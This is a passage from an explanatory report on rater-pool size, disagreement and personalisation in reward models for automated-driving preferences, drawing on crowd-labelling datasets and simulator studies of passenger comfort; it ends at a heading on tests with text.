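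| Panel size | Population split 55 to 45 | 60 to 40 | 80 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 40% | 20% |
| 3 | 43% | 35% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 32% | 6% |
| 25 | 31% | 15% | under 0.1% |
| 101 | 16% | 2% | under 0.1% |

A few raters are usually enough where nearly everyone agrees, but they are unreliable on close questions, which in driving probably include many matters of style. *Minority Reports* (2025) proves that the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially as a panel grows, but most slowly when opinion is nearly even. Its formula implies that adding two raters to a large panel cuts that chance by roughly 4% for a 60–40 split and 36% for an 80–20 split.

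These mistakes do not average out over a dataset if the same panel labels all of it. Suppose 1,000 pairs all pose the same choice between gentle and brisk following, and each rater always makes the same choice. If one panel of five judges every pair, there is a 32% chance that the majority label is wrong on all 1,000, and the reward model will learn the minority's preference with great confidence. If a different person judges each pair, the dataset still has 1,000 labels, but about 600 will favour gentle driving and 400 brisk driving. The chance that brisk labels outnumber gentle ones is then less than one in a billion.

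### More scenes or more people per scene

The number of people a project recruits doesn't determine how many of them judge each scene. A thousand people giving one label each could cover 1,000 scenes once or 100 scenes ten times. Recent work on testing AI models has mostly studied how many people should judge each item, and the best number depends on what the labels are for.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated tests of two AI models, one that answered just as human raters do and one with added errors. They asked how to divide a fixed number of labels between items and raters per item so that the test reliably favours the better model. When they scored the models by agreement with the majority label, it helped to have more items with fewer raters each. With 2,500 simulated judgements of toxic comments, the better model scored higher 86% of the time if one person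 judged each of 2,500 comments, but only 23% of the time if 250 people judged each of ten, presumably because ten-comment tests often end in ties. When they compared the full spread of human answers with the model's, the best designs usually had more than ten answers per item. For conversations rated for safety, 500 labels were enough to favour the better model reliably when 80 people rated each conversation.

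Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make a comparison more reproducible than collecting fewer responses on more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) ranked systems by their ratings and got more stable rankings from rating a set of documents once than from rating half of them twice. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which predicts how panels label emotions, spreading labels over more items worked better than concentrating them on fewer at all 15 budgets tested, and the difference was significant at 14. A second extra label on the same item still helped, but less than half as much as the first.

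A driving team that wants only an average reward should therefore cover many scenes, and one rater per scene is enough. If the team also wants to know how much people disagree, it needs ten or more raters on at least some of its scenes.

Most of these simulations treat each answer as if it came from a new person. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) tracks who gave which answer. In one of its datasets, people had labelled comments in batches of 20. When the analysis ignored these batches, 500 labels seemed enough to tell two models apart by accuracy, but when it kept each batch together, 2,500 were needed. In the effective-sample formula, a fivefold loss with 20 labels per person corresponds to an r of about 0.2. The comparison is rough because the paper tested only a few budgets, but it suggests that an r of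 0.1 is not an extreme assumption.

Agreement among raters can also level off long before a pool represents a population. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) reports that in simulations of image labelling, agreement rose steeply with the first few raters but little after six to eight. When the raters belonged to two sizeable camps with different conventions, agreement stayed low even as more raters were added. Six or eight people may be plenty for averaging out rating error, but a team can't infer from that number how many camps exist among passengers or how large each one is.

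### Sampling error and a biased pool

All the calculations so far assume that the team picks raters at random from the people it wants to serve. Picking too few causes sampling error, which shrinks as the pool grows. If the team recruits from the wrong population, it also introduces a bias that adding more raters from that population does not reduce.

Suppose again that 60% of passengers prefer gentle following, but the team recruits only car enthusiasts, 40% of whom prefer it. The majority of a three-person panel will still match the majority of passengers 35% of the time, by chance. That falls to 15% with 25 raters and 2% with 101, so a larger panel makes the wrong answer more likely. The raters may agree closely and the margin of error may be small, because both measure only how well the panel represents enthusiasts.

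Even an unlimited number of enthusiasts would lead the team to estimate that 40% of passengers prefer gentle following, which is 20 percentage points below the true 60%. The typical sampling error for six passengers picked at random is √(0.6 × 0.4/6), which is also 20 points. So six randomly chosen passengers would be as good a guide to this question as any number of enthusiasts, and seven would be better.

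Weighting can correct a known imbalance among the groups in a rater pool. Kalton and colleagues describe a country where 80% of people live in one region and 20% in the other, but a survey samples 1,000 from each. Giving the larger region's answers more weight restores the balance but reduces the effective sample from 2,000 to 1,471. A driving team could weight age groups the same way, as long as the older people it recruited resemble those it did not. Weighting cannot make up for a group that is missing from the pool altogether. *Who and What?* (2026) notes that matching a whole population's demographic make-up takes many annotators for each item, and suggests that datasets seldom do it because of the cost.

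Using a separate reward model for each driving style shrinks the population each model targets. If one driver in ten would choose an aggressive mode, a random pool of 90 drivers contains about nine whose preferences that mode should serve. For the aggressive reward model, m is then about nine, even though the project can truthfully report 90 raters.

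## How far people agree when they watch the same driving

How many raters a driving project needs depends on how much people disagree. The main public measurement of this comes from the self-driving company Motional. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) collected 40,560 judgements from 65 people on 1,682 pairs of simulated drives. The two drives in each pair went through the same traffic scene.

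### What the raters saw

The researchers built 92 scenes and about six different drives through each, 576 in total. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, watched two videos at a time and picked the one with the more reasonable driving. Each pair received about 24 answers on average, and each rater gave about 620.

Raters needed more than 3,000 approved tasks on the site, an approval rating of at least 97% and more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America. They also had to pass a test of easy pairs. This screening keeps out many careless raters, but also new drivers, people who don't drive and nearly everyone outside North America.

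The average drive broke four of the researchers' 14 driving rules, such as keeping clear of parked cars, and only about 4% of drives broke none. About 14% of the pairs contained a collision. The raters were therefore mostly judging which faults were worse, rather than choosing between two competent drives in different styles. Helou and colleagues also note that people find comfort and speed hard to judge from a simulation, so the results are weak evidence of how hard passengers want a car to brake.

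### From votes to majorities

For each pair, the researchers calculated an agreement score from n₁, the number of people who preferred the first drive, and n₂, the number who preferred the second:

a = |n₁ − n₂| / (n₁ + n₂)

The score, a, is 0 when the raters split evenly and 1 when they are unanimous. The majority's share of the raters is (1 + a)/2. For example, if 10 of 14 people choose the same drive, a is 6/14, or 0.43, and the majority is 71%. The last column below gives the accuracy of the study's best-known model, a random forest discussed later.

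| Agreement score | Size of majority | Pairs | Share of pairs | Random forest's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 50–60% | 180 | 11% | 60.9% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 60–70% | 146 | 9% | 65.2% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 70–80% | 325 | 19% | 75.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 80–90% | 268 | 16% | 82.7% |
| 0.8 to 1 | over 90% | 763 | 45% | 93.3% |

In about 45% of pairs, more than nine raters in ten chose the same drive. In about 19%, the majority was 70% or smaller. All 14 raters of one pair preferred a car that strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road to one that passed much too close to a vehicle on its right. Raters split 13 to 7 on another pair, which showed pedestrians on a crossing.

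The table probably overstates agreement a little, because small groups produce lopsided votes by chance. If 14 people chose at random, their majority would exceed 60% in 42% of pairs and 70% in 18%. Some pairs on which the population is evenly divided must therefore fall in the higher bands.

### How well one rater predicts another

The vote counts also allow a rough estimate of how much a project loses by asking only a few people. If we assume the majority in each band is the size of the band's midpoint, a randomly chosen rater sides with the majority on about 83% of pairs, and two randomly chosen raters agree on about 75%.

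Suppose a reward model reproduced its raters' majority answer on every pair. The table shows how often it would match the answer of a new person from the same population.

| Raters the model copies | Match with a new person's answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 15 | 82% |
| Everyone | 83% |

On this estimate, going from one rater to the whole population gains about eight percentage points, and going from one to five gains about two thirds of that. A few raters may therefore be nearly as good as a large group at judging which of two flawed drives is more reasonable.

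These figures are averages dominated by the clear pairs. When 95% of people agree on a pair, copying one rater predicts a new person's answer 90% of the time, and copying the majority predicts it 95% of the time. When 75% agree, the figures are 63% and 75%, so extra raters matter much more. The averages also hide how much panels differ. If one rater holds unusual views on a whole class of scenes, a model copying that rater could do far worse than 75%, and we can't tell from the vote counts how common such raters are.

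### What the models achieved

Helou and colleagues needed one correct answer per pair to train and test their models. They fitted the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes, which gave each drive a score, and labelled the higher-scoring drive in each pair as better. Among raters who had judged at least ten pairs, the median rater agreed with these labels 84.1% of the time. Each rater's own votes helped set the labels, which raises that figure slightly.

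For each pair of drives, the models received only the difference in how badly each drive broke the 14 rules, not the videos. The random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, matched the labels on 82.3% of pairs. Logistic regression, which gives each rule a weight and adds up the results, matched 79.1%. With this input, it is the same as a Bradley–Terry reward model with weighted features. The researchers' rulebook, with a decision tree for the pairs it could not rank, matched 78.4%.

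On the pairs each rater had judged, about 61% of the raters matched the labels more often than the random forest did.

The median rater's 84.1% agreement with the crowd is also not an upper limit for a model, because a model of the crowd need not share any one person's quirks. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, tested a new rulebook on the same data and got 80.9%, or 81.8% after tuning its thresholds. They attribute much of the remaining gap to variation in human judgement, citing the median rater's 84%. But the random forest's errors suggest that disagreement explains only part of the gap. Of the roughly 300 pairs it got wrong, about a third were pairs on which more than 80% of raters agreed.

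Some of those errors probably come from the rules. When Chang and colleagues let the rules' order of priority vary from scene to scene, agreement rose to about 86%. That figure measures how well the best ordering fits votes already collected, so it may overstate how well the method would predict new ones. In one scene, pedestrians walked close to the car, and the default rulebook favoured changing lanes to give them more room, but most raters wanted the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues suggest that it matters whether the car or the pedestrians closed the distance, which their rules don't account for.

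### What happens when disputed pairs are left out

The random forest's accuracy falls from 93.3% on the clearest pairs to 60.9% on the most disputed. When opinion is nearly even, a majority of 25 raters often picks the option that is less popular in the population. Even if a model captured the population's preferences perfectly, its predictions would differ from many of the labels on disputed pairs.

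That is a good reason to be careful with disputed pairs, but deleting them changes what a test measures. The same random forest would score about 87% without the pairs whose majority was 70% or smaller, and 93% with only the pairs in the top band, even though the model hadn't improved. Anyone comparing two driving benchmarks therefore needs to know how many pairs each team removed, which Song and colleagues don't report.

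Deleting contested pairs also hides the effect of using few raters. In the top band, a copy of one rater predicts a new person's choices with accuracy within about five points of the whole crowd's. A test restricted to such pairs could make a model trained on one engineer look almost as representative as one trained on thousands of drivers, even if the two would drive quite differently where people disagree.

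A better practice is to keep every pair and report accuracy by level of agreement, as Helou and colleagues did. A team can also check whether the model's confidence falls when people disagree. The random forest's confidence had a correlation of 0.73 with the agreement score, although its training labels recorded only which drive had won. A model trained on pooled labels can thus learn which choices will divide people without learning who will prefer which drive.

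### Mistakes, beliefs and tastes

A three-to-one vote might mean that everyone prefers the first drive but one answer in four is a mistake, or that a quarter of people firmly prefer the second drive. Asking the same people again would distinguish these cases, because only about 63% would repeat their answer in the first case and everyone would in the second. Helou and colleagues report no repeat ratings, so their agreement figures mix rating error with differences of taste.

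Some of the disagreement was error. The researchers used an old version of their simulator, and its videos did not always show clearly whether a collision had happened. In one pair, 5 of 34 raters chose the drive that hit a pedestrian over the one that hit a car, and some of those five may have missed the impact.

A newer and much smaller study shows the same difficulty. In *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs*, Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to compare seven pairs of trajectories drawn on a simple overhead map. One person skipped one pair, which left 146 votes.

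| Difference between the trajectories | Votes |
|---|---|
| One hits a car | 21–0 |
| One drives over a walkway | 21–0 |
| One hits a pedestrian | 20–1 |
| One takes a longer route | 19–2 |
| One stops short of the target | 15–6 |
| Both miss the target, one by more | 15–6 |
| One hits a cyclist | 13–7 |

Seven people chose the trajectory that hit the cyclist. Pohl and colleagues think the cyclist was probably hard to see on the map, since nearly everyone had rejected the other collisions. The two 15–6 votes look more like differences in taste, because some participants seem to have preferred a straighter, simpler path even if it ended further from the target. All three votes would appear as moderate disagreement in a pooled dataset, but a clearer image would probably resolve the disagreement over the cyclist and leave the other two votes as divided as before.

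The researchers also wrote a program that ranks trajectories by safety, then distance from the target, then length, and it agreed with 84.9% of the votes. It chose the majority's favourite in all seven pairs, so no program that gives everyone the same answer could have scored higher. But no pair made people choose between safety and progress, so the study can't show how they would weigh one against the other. A version of the program that puts reaching the target before safety gets the same score.

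People may also disagree because they expect different things of the car. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which people compared two legal drives along the same road. In one the car waits behind a slow vehicle, and in the other it overtakes and gets further in the same time. Choosing the overtaking drive requires trust that the car will return to its lane without a mishap, so two people who weigh safety against time in the same way could choose differently because only one of them trusts the car. Asking each of them how likely the car was to make a mistake might reveal this, but repeating the comparison a week later would not, since each might give the same answer as before.

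### Holding out raters as well as scenes

Helou and colleagues divided their data into five parts with no scenes in common, tested each model on the part left out of its training, and repeated the procedure ten times. The 82.3% is therefore a fair measure of prediction on new scenes. But the same 65 people supplied the labels for training and testing, so the figure does not directly measure how well the model would predict other people's labels.

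Researchers could test this by training a reward model on k randomly chosen raters' answers to some of the scenes. The model would then predict the remaining raters' answers to the other scenes, and they would score it against each person's own answers rather than a pooled label. They would repeat this with many random panels at each value of k and plot the average accuracy against k, along with the spread between panels and between the people tested.

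The total number of training answers should stay the same for every panel size k. Otherwise, accuracy could rise just because larger panels supply more data. With 600 answers in total, one rater would supply all 600, five would supply 120 each, and 20 would supply 30 each.

If the curve flattened after five raters, with little spread between panels, a small pool would be enough for people like these. If it kept rising, projects with one or two raters would be losing accuracy on everybody else. The curve's starting point, with a single rater, would also help show whether disagreement is mostly error or taste. Training on hundreds of scenes averages out a rater's random slips but preserves their tastes. A good model of one rater should therefore predict other people nearly as well as a model of the whole crowd does if most disagreement is error, and noticeably worse if most of it is taste.

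The public data do not seem to allow this test. Chang and colleagues reproduce part of the released file, in which each entry lists two drives and the number of people who preferred the first. In one scene, for example, eight people preferred one drive and two preferred the other. The sample has no rater identifiers. Motional must have had that information in 2021, because Helou and colleagues calculated how often each rater agreed with the labels. Releasing it with anonymous identifiers would let anyone run the test without collecting new judgements.

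No published study appears to have compared reward models trained on individual raters' driving preferences with one trained on their mixed labels. *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (Ding, Veer and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It trained separate reward models for individual annotators and another on their mixed labels, but the annotators judged which of two traffic scenes involved more interaction between road users. People could agree on that while disagreeing about how the car should drive.

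Even with identifiers, the test would cover only people like Motional's raters. A team serving passengers who have never driven would have to show some of those passengers the same pairs and add their answers to the test set.

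## What people prefer when they are driven

Motional's raters judged short videos of mostly flawed driving, whereas a passenger sits through a whole ride and feels the bends and stops. To study what passengers want, researchers take people on rides, usually in a simulator, and ask them to rate each one. The samples are small, but each person tries several driving styles, so researchers can compare the same person's ratings of different styles.

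### Drivers who want a gentler car than their own

An obvious way to find out how someone wants to be driven is to record their driving and copy it. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) tested this idea on 15 students in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, using a simulator that had a steering wheel and a projection screen but didn't move. In the first session, the students drove a 9.6-mile course. In the second, the simulator drove them through parts of it in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed out wobbles in the steering so that the students wouldn't recognise their own driving.

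The students rated each style for everyday use and for similarity to their own. The researchers scored how defensive each style was from measurements such as following distance and turning speed. On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own, and nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one of the four driving tasks. On each task, 80–93% preferred the style they believed was closest to theirs, but 46–67% were wrong about which style that was. The defensiveness of the style they preferred correlated at 0.86 with that of the style they thought was theirs, which correlated at only 0.40 with that of their actual style.

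Copying a person's driving fails here because a recording shows how they drive, and many people want something gentler as passengers. Basu and colleagues connect this with earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when they were not in control. Asking people to name their style also fails, because a person can sincerely ask for a car that "drives like me" and mean a gentler car than their own recordings would produce. Before the experiment, most of the students placed themselves near the middle of a scale from conservative to adventurous, and only one called himself conservative, so a developer who relied on these ratings would have given nearly everyone a medium setting.

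The correlation of 0.86 may also overstate how well people's view of their own driving predicts which rides they like. The students gave both ratings in the same interview, so some may have decided that a ride was their own driving because they enjoyed it.

The size of the shift towards defensive driving is uncertain too. The statistical test treated about 60 choices as independent, although they came from 15 people. The result also depended on which cars were on offer. The researchers put the measurements on a common scale, on which the average student should score about zero. In one lane-changing task, the "defensive" car scored −0.22, making it less defensive than the average student, and the students preferred cars that were on average more aggressive than their own driving. In another, the defensive car scored 1.33 and the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than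 their own. Because the students could only choose among four cars, we don't know what style they would have chosen freely. In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, 14 participants adjusted the style themselves on a screen, and their preferred automated driving still often differed from how they drove.

### Lane position and oncoming trucks

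A study in a more realistic simulator, with a complete car cabin on a moving platform, found a similar result for steering. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) began with 42 people in Germany, but ten stopped early because of motion sickness. The remaining 32 rode along five kilometres of winding country road in four driving styles, each in clear weather and in rain, and met four oncoming trucks on every ride.

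The researchers based the car's behaviour on measurements of real drivers. The passive car accelerated gently, cut corners only slightly and moved about 22 centimetres away from the lane centre for an oncoming truck. The sportive car cut corners much more, took bends harder and barely reacted to trucks. A third car aimed for the lane centre throughout. The fourth replayed the participant's own steering, which the researchers had secretly recorded while a computer controlled the speed.

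| Style | Comfort out of 10 | Standard deviation of comfort | Relaxation without oncoming traffic | Relaxation with oncoming traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 8.4 | 1.4 | 1.34 | 1.31 |
| Lane centre | 7.9 | 1.6 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Own steering | 7.1 | 2.5 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Sportive | 5.8 | 2.4 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

People's own steering came third, and only 18% clearly recognised it. Participants' comfort ratings also varied much more for their own steering than for the passive car's gentle ride. But half of the participants had never used a driving simulator, so they may have steered clumsily, and a replay would repeat that. The low ratings may partly reflect how people steer in an unfamiliar machine.

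Oncoming trucks made people significantly less relaxed in every style except the passive one. Only 15% clearly noticed that the styles reacted differently to oncoming traffic, and 20% noticed no difference at all. Most of these people could not have asked for the 22 centimetres in a questionnaire or a settings menu, even though they were more relaxed when they got it. A reward model could learn this preference from ratings of rides if its inputs include lane position and oncoming traffic.

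### People who want a livelier ride

People prefer gentle driving on average, but some want the opposite. Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023), in *MAVERIC*, built a system that summarises a person's driving in three numbers, copies their style, and can make the copy more aggressive or more cautious. They trained it on 30 people and tested it on another 24, half recruited internally and half from the general public. Each of the 24 drove on a simulated motorway in light traffic, then rode with a copy of their own style, an aggressive version, a cautious version and one that changed other aspects of the style.

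More than 20% preferred the aggressive version to the copy, and more than 25% preferred the cautious one. A car that always drove a little more gently than its owner would therefore suit some of these people better and others worse.

Personality accounted for some of the differences. More conscientious people tended to rate the cautious version above the copy, with a correlation of 0.71 for ratings of the car's competence. People more open to new experiences tended to find the aggressive version comfortable, but this finding is much weaker. It was the only significant result for openness, while conscientiousness produced eight. If the researchers tested five personality traits against four ratings in two comparisons, they ran 40 tests, and about two would look significant by chance alone. Schrum and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

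They also found that people who described themselves as fast drivers thought the aggressive version was more competent and trustworthy than the copy. Peng's doctoral thesis found less difference between personalities. People who seek thrills and people who avoid them both found a defensive human style more comfortable than an aggressive human style or a robotic one.

Studies of age and driving preferences have had mixed results. An overview of driving comfort on Encyclopedia.pub describes one study in which younger and older people both preferred a younger driver's style, and another in which younger drivers preferred a defensive style and strongly rejected their own. In a third, older drivers preferred their own style to a more aggressive one. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because each study offered different alternatives. *Cross-Cultural Expectations From Self-Driving Cars*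 cites a simulator study in which drivers preferred their own style to a faster one. This is compatible with the results of Basu and colleagues, because the alternatives again differed and people chose the gentler option in both studies.

Comparing countries is harder in a simulator. *Cross-cultural differences in the acceptance of decisions of automated vehicles* covered China, Germany, Japan and the US, but participants judged four overtaking scenarios online. Its results can be used to compare which decisions people accept, but not how a ride feels to them.

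### Learning from the moments when drivers step in

Since neither a recording nor a label is reliable, a car could learn from the corrections people make while it drives. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, using a system that controls speed but leaves the steering to the driver. The system starts with a planned speed for every point on a route. When the driver presses a pedal, it moves the start of the correction up to three seconds earlier, because people react late. It then averages the planned speed with the driver's, because people tend to overcorrect, and smooths the result. If the plan is 80 km/h and the driver accelerates to 100, the next plan is about 90. If the driver accelerates to 100 again, the plan after that is about 95.

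The 43 participants were regular users of driver assistance, recruited internally. In a moving simulator, they drove a 4.5-kilometre country road three times with the standard system and then three times with the learning one. They could intervene on the first two drives with each system.

| | Standard system | Learning system |
|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with speed and acceleration (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
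| Share of time using the pedals | 22% | 12% |
| Share of time with a changed speed setting | 40% | 12% |

Forty of the 43 participants rated the learning system's speeds more highly than the standard system's. But they all used the standard system first, because the learning system had to learn from their corrections to it, and they had heard that the systems would adjust to them in some way. Practice and expectation could both have raised the later scores. The last row of the table exaggerates the change, since the researchers counted only new adjustments for the learning system but all the time spent at an adjusted speed for the standard one. The fall in pedal use is better evidence that people liked the learning system's speeds.

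Six people gave the standard system the higher overall rating. Several participants preferred the learning system's speeds but marked it down because it didn't explain what it was doing, for example when it drove faster than the speed shown on the display. A reward model trained on overall satisfaction would score the driving lower because of complaints about the display.

Schwager and colleagues also cite their earlier research on real roads, which found that drivers consistently intervened in a few curves but not in similar ones. A single aggressiveness setting could not match this preference, because it would slow the car in all of those curves or none. Learning the speed at each place solves the problem on a familiar commute, but the experiment used only one route, so it does not show that the system could predict the same driver's preferences on a new road.

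### How steady one person's judgement is

If people's ratings changed from one ride to the next, a reward model could fit them closely and still predict the next day's ratings badly. Van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025) gave 32 people the same simulated rides twice in one session to check whether their ratings were consistent (*Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*). The car rounded a bend and braked for a stop sign, either calmly or dynamically, with or without a pedestrian crossing. Participants used a knob to rate their comfort from 0 to 10 throughout each ride.

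The researchers describe most people's repeats as reasonably to very consistent. They also measured the mismatch between each person's two comfort curves by lining up the curves in time and adding up the differences. With a pedestrian present, the median mismatch was about 18 for both driving styles. Without one, it was 25 for the calm style and 37 for the dynamic style. People apparently repeated themselves more closely when they had something definite to react to. Familiarity may explain part of the gap, because everyone's first two rides had no pedestrian.

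The number of ratings excluded from the study is a poor measure of how inconsistent people were. Van Elburg and colleagues set their cut-off at the 85th percentile of the mismatches, so about 15% of the repeats would have exceeded it however consistent people had been. They then adjusted the selection by eye. Some exclusions look like rating errors, since two people seem to have turned the knob the wrong way on one ride. The researchers also excluded all of another participant's ratings because the scores looked unrealistic and the participant said it was normal for a car to "nudge" a pedestrian. That view may be alarming, but it is an opinion about driving, and better instructions would not remove it.

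Expectations can also change a rating even when the ride stays the same. Before the last four rides, the researchers falsely told participants that the car might now hit a pedestrian. One participant then found the dynamic style more aggressive than before and was surprised to learn that it had not changed.

The experiment included a small test on new people, which is rare in this field. The researchers trained a model to predict comfort from the car's motion, leaving out one participant at a time. The predictions correlated with the comfort ratings of all 14 people tested this way. But everyone had felt the same few rides, and comfort usually fell during the same braking. The correlation therefore shows that the model could predict when people would become less comfortable, but it doesn't show whether the model could predict how much each person would mind or which driving style they would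 choose.

A study at Honda found much less consistent judgements. Kidera, Miyaguchi and Yanagisawa (2025), in *Evaluation of "As-Intended" Vehicle Dynamics using the Active Inference Framework*, asked 60 licensed drivers to steer a simulated car along the centre of a course and score from 0 to 10 how far it behaved as they intended. Scores for the same car varied widely between people and between one person's repeated runs. A professional test driver's scores followed the amount of corrective steering much more closely (correlation −0.79) than the 60 drivers' scores did (−0.33).

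The comparison was uneven, because the professional drove all 12 simulated cars and each ordinary driver drove only one. Someone who has tried only one car has little basis for choosing between a 5 and an 8. Ordinary drivers may also have been getting better at the course, so their scores could have changed because they were controlling the car better or worse. The raters were also driving, so the result may not apply to passengers. Even so, it shows why developers like to rely on one expert, whose consistent ratings make a reward model easier to train. That consistency doesn't mean that more people share the expert's preferences.

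The evidence over longer periods is more encouraging. Beggiato and colleagues, in *Long-term One-year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving*, studied 28 people aged 20 to 72 and found that discomfort was "rather stable" after a year, although it differed strongly between individuals. None of these experiments repeated a ride over several ordinary days, when a person might be late for work one day and relaxed the next.

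Changes from scene to scene are better documented. Basu and colleagues found that the gap between the driving style people preferred and their own differed significantly between tasks. Haselberger and colleagues found that comfort in the sportive car fell from 6.3 in clear weather to 5.3 in rain. These changes are not rating error, so a reward model can learn them if its inputs include the traffic and weather. A model given only the car's speed and steering would treat them as noise.

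### Watching a drive and riding in it

Most of the datasets described earlier come from people who watched videos or looked at plots of the car's path. A plot can show that one car stops ten metres later than another, but the viewer doesn't feel the harder braking or worry, as a passenger might, that the car won't stop.

Van Elburg and colleagues found that a pedestrian's effect on passenger comfort depended on driving style. The car's motion up to the stop was the same with and without the pedestrian. In the calm style, the pedestrian made no significant difference to comfort, but in the dynamic style the loss of comfort doubled. A model given only the forces on the passenger would miss this effect. Someone watching a video could see the pedestrian but would have to imagine the braking.

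Online studies can be far larger. In *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025), 2,164 people rated the risk they perceived in video clips. A sample that large gives a precise average for viewers, but if feeling the motion changes people's judgements, adding more viewers will not correct for the lack of motion.

Asking people about their general attitudes is also a risky substitute for taking them on a ride. In *Want a Ride?*, Del Re, Sauer and colleagues (2024) took 12 people out in an automated car and found that their attitudes to automated driving did not affect how often they intervened or where they looked. They conclude that studies without field tests may be unreliable. The warning is sensible, but their evidence is weak. With 12 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so the experiment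 could easily have missed a moderate effect.

None of these studies had the same people judge the same drives both as viewers and as passengers. A direct test would show participants pairs of clips, let them ride both versions some days later and count how often their preferences changed. A second group would need to ride each pair twice, because people also change their minds between identical rides. Only the extra changes in the first group would be due to the difference between watching and riding. Until someone runs such a test, reward models trained on clips are more credible about things a viewer can see, such as a collision or a very small gap, than about how hard to brake.

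### What small, local samples can establish

A small experiment can refute a general assumption. Basu and colleagues' 15 students and Haselberger and colleagues' 32 volunteers often rated other driving styles above their own, so people do not always want to be driven the way they drive. Small samples can also detect large differences that nearly everyone shares. The 40 to 3 split between the two systems tested by Schwager and colleagues would be extremely unlikely if people had no real preference.

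Small groups of raters are much worse at measuring how common a preference is. If a quarter of 24 randomly chosen people want a more cautious car, the true share in the population could plausibly be from 12% to 45%. That range is too wide for a company to decide whether cautious driving should be the default or an option for a few.

The participants were not a random sample. Haselberger and colleagues list 20 earlier experiments on preferred driving style. The largest had 72 participants, about half had 24 or fewer, and at least seven of the experiments were German. Each experiment's participants came from a single country, and only two experiments took place in ordinary motorway traffic. A preference for gentle driving has appeared across different countries and simulators, which makes it more believable as a general tendency. Taking an exact following distance or braking force from any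 one experiment would be riskier.

Basu and colleagues, Haselberger and colleagues, and Kidera and colleagues required participants to have a driving licence, and Schwager and colleagues wanted regular users of driver assistance. These experiments leave out people who cannot drive, who have much to gain from an automated car. Simulators also exclude some of the most sensitive passengers. Ten people left Haselberger and colleagues' study with motion sickness, and they might have had the strongest views on how a car should take a bend.

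## Reward models that adapt to each person

Passengers often prefer different rides, so a driving system trained with a single reward model cannot give each of them the ride they like. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a question where 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. A system given no information about who is asking can always give the more popular answer, which leaves 49% of people dissatisfied every time. Or it can give each answer as often as people prefer it, which leaves everyone dissatisfied about half the time. A system given each person's preference could satisfy everyone.

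Adapting a reward model to each person assumes that people have stable preferences, and pooled data cannot show whether they do. If a team stores an anonymous identifier with each judgement, it can check whether the same people keep choosing the same way. Barreto and colleagues point out that storing the identifier is a small extra requirement, because the information already exists when the rater answers.

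### Shared features and personal weights

Identifiers show how a team's own raters differ, but most passengers will never have rated anything. Building a reward model from scratch for each of them would take more comparisons than most people would sit through. The method proposed by Barreto and colleagues therefore separates what people care about from how much each person cares about it. Person h's reward for a trajectory is

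R(trajectory, h) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_d f_d

The features f₁ to f_d are the same for everyone, but each person h has their own weights w₁ to w_d. The hurried and cautious raters in the earlier example had rewards of this form, with two features chosen by hand. Here, a neural network learns the features from the raters' choices.

In training, the network turns each option into d numbers, and each rater has a separate list of d weights. The team trains the network and weights together with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and each answer updates the network and only the weights of the rater who gave it. The team then freezes the network. When a new person compares a few pairs, the team fits only that person's d weights, using logistic regression. This problem is convex, so the fitting cannot get stuck on a second-best solution.

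The team has to choose d, the number of features, carefully. The model cannot represent how raters differ if it has too few features. If it has too many, training can give each rater features of their own, which amounts to a separate model per rater and is little use for anyone new.

### Fitting one new rider

Suppose training on driving data has produced three features: progress, distance to the car ahead, and smoothness of braking. The first two are measured in units of ten metres, and the third in steps on a scale. Real learned features rarely have such clear meanings. A new rider compares 30 pairs of trajectories, ten of each kind in the table.

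| What trajectory A offers compared with B | Times the rider chose A | What the model infers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres more progress | 7 of 10 | progress weight = ln(7/3) = 0.85 |
| 10 metres more progress, 10 metres less distance | 3 of 10 | progress − distance = ln(3/7) = −0.85 |
| 10 metres more progress, braking one step harsher | 2 of 10 | progress − smoothness = ln(2/8) = −1.39 |

The weights are therefore 0.85 for progress, 1.69 for distance and 2.23 for smoothness. Logistic regression would give the same values and also works when every pair is different.

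The model can now predict a choice unlike any the rider has made. Compared with trajectory B, trajectory A gains 20 metres of progress, ends 10 metres closer to the car ahead and brakes one step more harshly. Its relative score is 2 × 0.85 − 1.69 − 2.23, or about −2.23, so the rider should choose it about 10% of the time. This rider values distance twice as much as progress, while the hurried rater valued it half as much as progress and the cautious rater three times as much. The model can make this prediction even if no rater had the same weights as the new rider.

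But thirty answers give only a rough estimate. Choosing A in seven cases out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 90%, which would put the progress weight between −0.4 and 2.1.

### Tests on text

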